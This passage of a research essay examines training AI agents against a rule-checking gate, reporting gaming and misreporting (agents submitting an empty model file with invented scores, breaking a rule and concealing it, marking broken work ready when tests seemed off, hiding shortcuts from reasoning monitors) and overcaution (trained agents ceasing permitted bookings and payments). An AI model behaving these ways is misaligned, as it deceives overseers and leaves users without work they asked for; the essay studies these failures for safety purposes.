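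The training signal came from a gate that the NOMOS compiler built from a one-page security policy for each area. Each of the gate's rules attaches a ready-made condition on the conversation so far to a list of tools, and is not an LTL formula. For example, one banking rule forbids a payment if the user never named the payee and the payee doesn't appear in earlier account records. An engineer could also express this rule in LTL, like Kekatos and colleagues' rule about known payees. But NOMOS rules can't express duties, so the study provides no evidence on obligations such as filing a receipt.

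Yu first trained the model to imitate 158 of its own runs that had completed the task without breaking a rule. Yu then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of runs to make the preferred run more likely relative to the rejected one. In each of the 113 pairs, the preferred run was successful and compliant. The rejected run came from the same task and ended just after its first forbidden call, which focused the training on that call.

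Yu also trained comparison models with other kinds of rejected runs. The table shows results on user tasks that Yu kept out of training, with attacks present and the gate off.

| Rejected runs used in training | Runs with a violation | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training at all | 37.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| None (imitation stage only) | 28.8% | 5.5% | 40.2% |
| Failures without a violation | 31.9% | 6.5% | 41.0% |
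| Failures of any kind | 20.2% | 1.2% | 45.1% |
| Successful attacks | 22.0% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
| Runs that broke the gate's rules | 10.3% | 0.5% | 39.9% |

DPO alone doesn't explain the improvement, because training with violation-free failures as the rejected runs left the violation rate at 31.9%. The trained model committed fewer violations when more of the rejected runs contained them. The violation-free comparison had only 73 pairs, but when Yu trained on 73 pairs based on the gate's verdicts, the rate still fell to 6.2%.

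Training with rejected runs chosen by attack success stopped attacks as well as training with rejected runs chosen by the gate's verdicts, but left about twice as many violations. Choosing by attack success misses runs that contain a forbidden call but don't achieve the attacker's goal.

Cutting each rejected run at the forbidden call may also have helped. When Yu cut the same runs at a random point instead, violations rose from 9.2% to 16.9%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the difference could be due to chance.

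### Results with the gate off

The trained agent did well on the first test. Its violations fell by almost three quarters even though nothing blocked them. With the gate on, the gate intervened in 8.8% of runs, down from 39.2%. Yu recommends keeping the gate, which makes sense because the agent still attempts a forbidden call in about one run in ten.

The same rules were used to choose the training examples and score the test, so the score can't reveal mistakes in the rules. The rate of successful attacks, which fell from 12.4% to 0.5%, is a more independent measure because AgentDojo determines it and the main training method didn't use it. But an agent that avoids sending money would also resist these attacks, so we can't tell from this drop whether the agent learned the rule.

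After training, a second model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, showed a similar drop in violations, from 37.3% to 10.2%. The share of tasks it completed also fell, from 48.6% to 38.0%.

### Results on unfamiliar tasks and rules

The improvement held when Yu used an attack template absent from training, with violations falling from 37.7% to 11.0%.

In a harder test, Yu trained an agent only on banking and travel tasks and tested it on workspace tasks. Violations fell from 34.8% to 16.7%. An agent that had trained on all three areas reached 14.1%, so leaving out workspace cost little. But two of the workspace tools also appear in the travel tasks, and most of the improvement came from them:

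| Workspace action | Also in the training areas? | Runs with a violation, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a calendar event | yes | 22.6% | 8.3% |
| Send an email | yes | 16.1% | 0% |
| Delete an email | no | 2.6% | 0% |
| Delete a file | no | 3.9% | 8.3% |

The workspace rules also reuse two conditions from the travel rules, including a ban on acting on a target the user never named. Yu interprets the result as transfer of this shared habit and does not claim that the agent understands policies in general. This interpretation fits the table, where violations increased for one of the two unfamiliar tools.

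Elkoussy and Perez's test has a similar limit because it renamed the tools but kept the same procedures. A stricter test would give the agent a written policy that differs from the training rules, such as one that allows a payment to an unknown payee after a manager approves it. An agent that had only learned a habit would keep refusing these payments even with approval.

### Permitted and forbidden versions of an action

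The third test shows whether an agent has learned the condition in a rule or has only learned to avoid a tool. In the example trace, under the "unchanged since verification" reading, the agent may call pay(B) right after looking up B at position 3, but not after B's details change at position 4. An agent that has learned the rule would pay after the lookup and look B up again after the change.

Yu's version keeps the history fixed and varies the target of the call. Yu took 41 points from recorded runs at which the agent could call a guarded tool with either a permitted or a forbidden target, and let each model take the next turn. Converted from percentages to counts, the results were:

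| Model | Permitted call | Forbidden call | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8 | 23 | 10 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on violation-free failures | 9 | 18 | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the gate's verdicts | 10 | 0 | 31 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 6 | 8 | 27 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on the gate's verdicts | 10 | 0 | 31 |

Training eliminated the forbidden calls and slightly increased the permitted ones, so the agents were still using some guarded tools. But the larger model made 23 fewer forbidden calls and only two more permitted ones. In most situations where it had previously made a forbidden call, it now made neither kind.

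The larger model's ten permitted calls were all payments, scheduled payments or emails. It never booked a hotel or created a calendar event, whether or not the policy allowed it. It therefore seems to have learned a condition for calling some tools and learned to avoid others.

Thirteen of the 41 situations also appeared in the larger model's rejected training runs, which may have helped it. The smaller model had no such overlap and also made no forbidden calls.

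### Agents that stop acting

The same avoidance appeared in complete tasks. With the three areas combined, the share of completed tasks that required a change, such as a payment or a calendar entry, barely moved, going from 21.5% to 21.1%. The separate figures, from one training run, are very different:

| Area | Completed before training | Completed after training |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 25.0% | 25.0% |
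| Travel | 64.3% | 0% |
| Workspace | 12.9% | 23.7% |

The travel tasks in this group required a calendar event, but the trained agent no longer created any. In banking, its permitted payments fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 runs. That drop is hard to interpret because the rules also permit payments that an attacker requested if the payee is already in the account history.

The agent avoided only tools that the gate had often refused during training, and hadn't become passive in general. It created files about as often as before, using a tool that no rule covers.

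In a more extreme case, Yu trained a customer service agent on the airline tasks from τ²-bench, with a hand-written set of rules as the judge. After the DPO stage, the agent made no changes to any booking in 60 simulated conversations, so it had zero violations out of zero changes. It still completed 31.7% of the tasks, compared with 21.7% for the untrained model and 40.0% just before the DPO stage. The benchmark only compares the final database with the expected one, so an agent can pass some tasks without changing anything.

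This agent has a lower violation rate and higher task success than the untrained model, so a report that gave only those two measures would hide the problem. Counting permitted actions reveals it, just as counting how often a rule is activated reveals vacuous compliance in a single run.

Training can teach a model to avoid tool calls even when there are no policy rules. In *S1-VL* (2026), a model for scientific images received a perfect tool-use score if it never called a tool, and it soon stopped calling them. The researchers fixed this by giving no tool-use credit for zero calls and adding a bonus for making at least one call.

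### Why training needs permitted examples

If every payment in the training data appears in a rejected run, "never pay" and "pay only payees the user named" fit the data equally well. The first rule is simpler, and the training contains no evidence that it's wrong.

Yu concludes that a guarded action must appear in both permitted and forbidden contexts for training on whole runs to identify the condition that separates them. The banking data didn't meet this requirement because none of the compliant runs contained a legitimate payment.

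Training on both legitimate and rejected uses of a tool does not always keep an agent using it. The recorded travel runs included 25 legitimate calendar events, but the trained agent still stopped creating calendar events. Yu then limited each tool's rejected examples to twice the number of its legitimate uses. Across the three areas, this raised task completion to 43.9%, with violations at 11.0%. The gain came from workspace tasks. In travel, the agent still completed none of the tasks that required a change.

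A related problem in the airline data was that 95% to 99% of successful runs already complied with the rules, so the monitor's verdict added little to the choice of preferred runs. The rejected runs consisted largely of booking changes, which the tasks also require.

A direct remedy would be to create the missing pairs. For the payment agent, an engineer could copy a history in which a payment is acceptable and add a change of bank details just before the payment. The preferred action would be to pay in the original and to look up the payee again in the copy. Yu's experiments don't test this method.

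### Errors in the rules become errors in the reward

When a gate blocks a call it should have allowed, an agent trained on its verdicts may learn not to propose that call at all. Some of the missing examples in Yu's study came from such mistakes.

In one banking task, the user asked the agent to pay a bill that contained the account number. The rule rejected the payment because the user hadn't named the account and it wasn't in the payment history. This task's payments were the only successful ones in the banking training data, so the agent had no approved example of a payment. Across all three areas, 71 successful training runs contained a supposed violation, and in 26 of them the rules had rejected the action the user wanted.

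The travel rule for calendar events had a cruder fault. It counted a change as requested only if the user's messages contained one of twelve expressions, such as "change", "schedule" or "send". One user asked the agent to "add an event", which contains none of them. On travel tasks that required a change, turning the gate on reduced the untrained model's success rate from 64.3% to 21.4%.

The same rule was also too permissive, and errors of this kind make an agent look more compliant than it is. The rule checked only that the user had asked for some change, so a request to cancel something could also allow an attacker's calendar event. The score doesn't count that event as a violation, so training wouldn't discourage it.

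Yu recommends replaying the untrained model's successful runs before training and listing every requested action that the rules refuse. This check finds all the wrong refusals described above, although Yu trained on the rules without correcting them. The check can't find rules that allow too much. To find those, an engineer could look for successful attacks in which the rules refused nothing.

### Verification steps that change nothing

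An agent can also pass a monitor by performing a verification step and ignoring its result. The fourth test checks for this with two runs that differ only in what the lookup returns. In one run, it returns the account number on the invoice, and in the other it returns a different number. If the agent pays the invoice in both runs, the lookup result did not affect its decision to pay.

*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this behaviour "tool-call hacking" and studies it in agents that search for information. These agents earn rewards for correctly formatted tool calls and correct answers, so an agent that already knows the answer can earn both without using the search results. One sign of the problem is that the agent's reasoning and answer stay the same when the search results change meaningfully.

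To discourage it, Ma and colleagues make the agent state after each search whether the results were useful and which ones it relied on. A program can check that the cited results exist, but an agent could cite them without using them. The reward therefore also includes what is in effect the fourth test. The training degrades the evidence that the agent called useful and rewards the agent if its confidence in that judgement falls.

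Other experiments show how easily training can reward an agent for making calls, whether or not they are useful. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) describes a model for chemistry questions that was rewarded for making the required calls and not penalised for extra ones. It made an average of 18.33 calls per question when 3.15 were enough, and about half were repeats. In 97% of runs it used up its calls without answering. Adding a penalty for unnecessary calls solved the problem.

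A smaller bonus can have a milder version of this effect. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026), models could zoom in on part of an image and received an extra 0.1 reward for a correct answer that used the tool. One model then zoomed more often, both on questions it would otherwise have got wrong and on questions it could already answer. Zooming corrected more errors but also introduced more, so the bonus mainly affected how often the model zoomed.

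If a checker inspects only the form of a result, an agent can also fake the work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested models on tasks with several required steps. In one task, an agent had to train and evaluate a machine-learning model. The agent read the checking program, found that the program never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file and a report with invented scores. The checker accepted both.

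Thaman found such exploits in 13.9% of runs by DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned mainly through reinforcement learning, and 0.6% of runs by DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same base model. This suggests reinforcement learning can encourage shortcuts, although their training also differed in other ways. Both models are old, and Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

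### What agents do after a failed check

Verification can be useless even when an agent makes a sincere effort. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents that solve tasks by typing commands. They located the point at which each agent first had a complete solution, reconstructed that state, and used the benchmark's official checker to determine whether the solution was correct. They could then compare the truth with the agent's own check:

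| Measure | Average across the ten agents |
|---|---|
| Agent checked its complete solution | 99.53% |
| Agent detected the error in a wrong solution | 61.43% |
| Solution was wrong when the agent reported an error | 92.65% |
| Solution was correct when the agent's check found no error | 51.52% |
| Agent repaired an error it had detected | 49.36% |

A monitor for a rule such as "check the solution before finishing" would therefore find almost no violations, although when an agent's own check found no errors, the solution was correct only about half the time. Multiplying the detection and repair rates suggests that agents detected and fixed about 30% of their wrong solutions.

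These figures don't show that agents ignored failed checks, because an agent may try to fix an error and fail. The fourth test needs to distinguish an agent that tries to respond to a failed check from one that continues as if the check had passed. This is easier to observe in a payment task, where the agent only has to withhold the payment.

Luo and colleagues also improved the checks. They had a small model produce a solution and a stronger model verify and repair it, then trained the small model on successful examples of verification and repair. Success rose by 9.74 to 16.85 percentage points across three models. Training an agent how to use a check may thus be more useful than rewarding it for running one.

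An agent may also understand that a check has failed and break the rule anyway. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes one agent that received an unexpected response from a tool. In its written reasoning, the agent identified the applicable rule and a safe refusal that would have complied, but it broke the rule and concealed this from the user. This single case can't be used to estimate how common the behaviour is.

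None of these experiments ran the fourth test on agents trained on a procedural monitor's verdicts, and no published study appears to have done so. Such a study would need to include failures that the training rules don't cover. If the reward already requires the account number to match, for example, a mismatch only tests whether the agent learned that rule. A lookup that returns a matching number with the note "supplier reports that this account was hacked" would better test whether the agent understands what the lookup is for.

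### Agents that believe nobody is checking

Turning the gate off differs from the fifth test because the agent may not know whether a gate is present. Yu's agent attempted violations in 9.2% of runs with the gate off and 8.8% with it on. Yu didn't vary what the agent was told about the gate, so these similar rates are weak evidence of how the agent would behave if it expected no check.

The closest evidence comes from *why do models task game*, a study of models that appear to finish a task without doing so. In one environment, DeepSeek v4 Pro had to make a chart load in under 150 milliseconds without changing how it looked, and to mark the work as ready only if it succeeded. The project's automatic test for speed and appearance was out of service, and the model could read this in the project notes.

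In two of 77 runs, the model met the time limit by spoiling the chart, noted that the automatic test wouldn't detect this, and marked the work as ready. The researchers restarted one of these runs many times from a point shortly before the decision. The false claims stopped when they added a notice that the test was working again. A notice that the test was still out of service had little effect, so a reminder of the test alone doesn't explain the change.

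This is good evidence that a belief about oversight can cause a model to break a rule. But it comes from one run of a rare behaviour, so it can't show how often this happens.

A second environment more closely resembles a monitor with known weaknesses. The model had to write a program that checks every Python file in a project before new work is saved. The project already had 258 errors, and in 69 of 100 runs the model avoided fixing them, usually by checking only the files about to be saved. This shortcut became less common when the prompt said that a grader would review the program, but the drop was smaller for a simple text-matching grader than for a senior engineer.

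With the text-matching grader, the model's most common solution was a program that checked all the files, but only when someone saved a Python file. The model's reasoning often included speculation that the grader would check only for a particular command. An agent that can guess how a monitor classifies events might adapt to the monitor in the same way.

DeepSeek v4 Pro had not been trained on a procedural monitor's verdicts in these experiments, and no published study seems to have run the fifth test on an agent that had. Good behaviour on the test is also hard to interpret, because the agent may have internalised the rule or may suspect that it is being tested. Equal behaviour in both conditions is convincing only if there is some evidence that the agent believed the conditions differed.

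### Training on written reasoning

Training can also change what an agent reveals about its behaviour. Google estimated this effect from a small training run in which the training signal acted directly on a model's written reasoning. The run did not contribute to any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

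| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | fell by 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the signs in the solutions reflect the number of shortcuts, and the model took 100 at the start, it would have left about 11 unmentioned. By the end there would be 126 shortcuts, about 46 of them unmentioned. An observer who read only the reasoning would have seen the number of shortcuts fall from about 89 to about 80 while the behaviour got worse.

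In a comparable run without access to the model's reasoning, the words about shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. But *CoT Monitoring*, an earlier OpenAI study, found that adding a reasoning monitor to the reward could still produce more capable and better-aligned agents when training optimised only lightly against the monitor.

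The result doesn't carry over directly to rewards for tool calls. A model can stop describing a shortcut in its written reasoning and still take it, but a log of tool calls records the payment itself. If the log is complete, an agent can avoid the penalty for an unverified payment only by making the lookup, leaving the supplier unpaid, or finding a way to pay that the monitor doesn't recognise as a payment.

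The lesson does carry over when the trace contains only a sign of what the rule requires. A lookup call is a sign that the agent checked the account, and Agent-C's `action_confirmed` call is a sign that the customer agreed. An agent can learn to make either call without actually checking the account or getting the customer's agreement. Engineers can reduce this risk by taking confirmations from the customer's own messages and requiring the payment to match the lookup's result.

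Rewards based on tool calls may also indirectly affect the agent's reasoning. If an agent writes "I'll skip the lookup", skips it, and receives a low reward, GRPO makes both the action and the honest sentence less likely. Google's comparison run suggests that this effect can be small, but it is only one run. Anyone who plans to use an agent's reasoning to investigate violations should measure how often the agent mentions its violations before and after training, even if the monitor never reads the reasoning.
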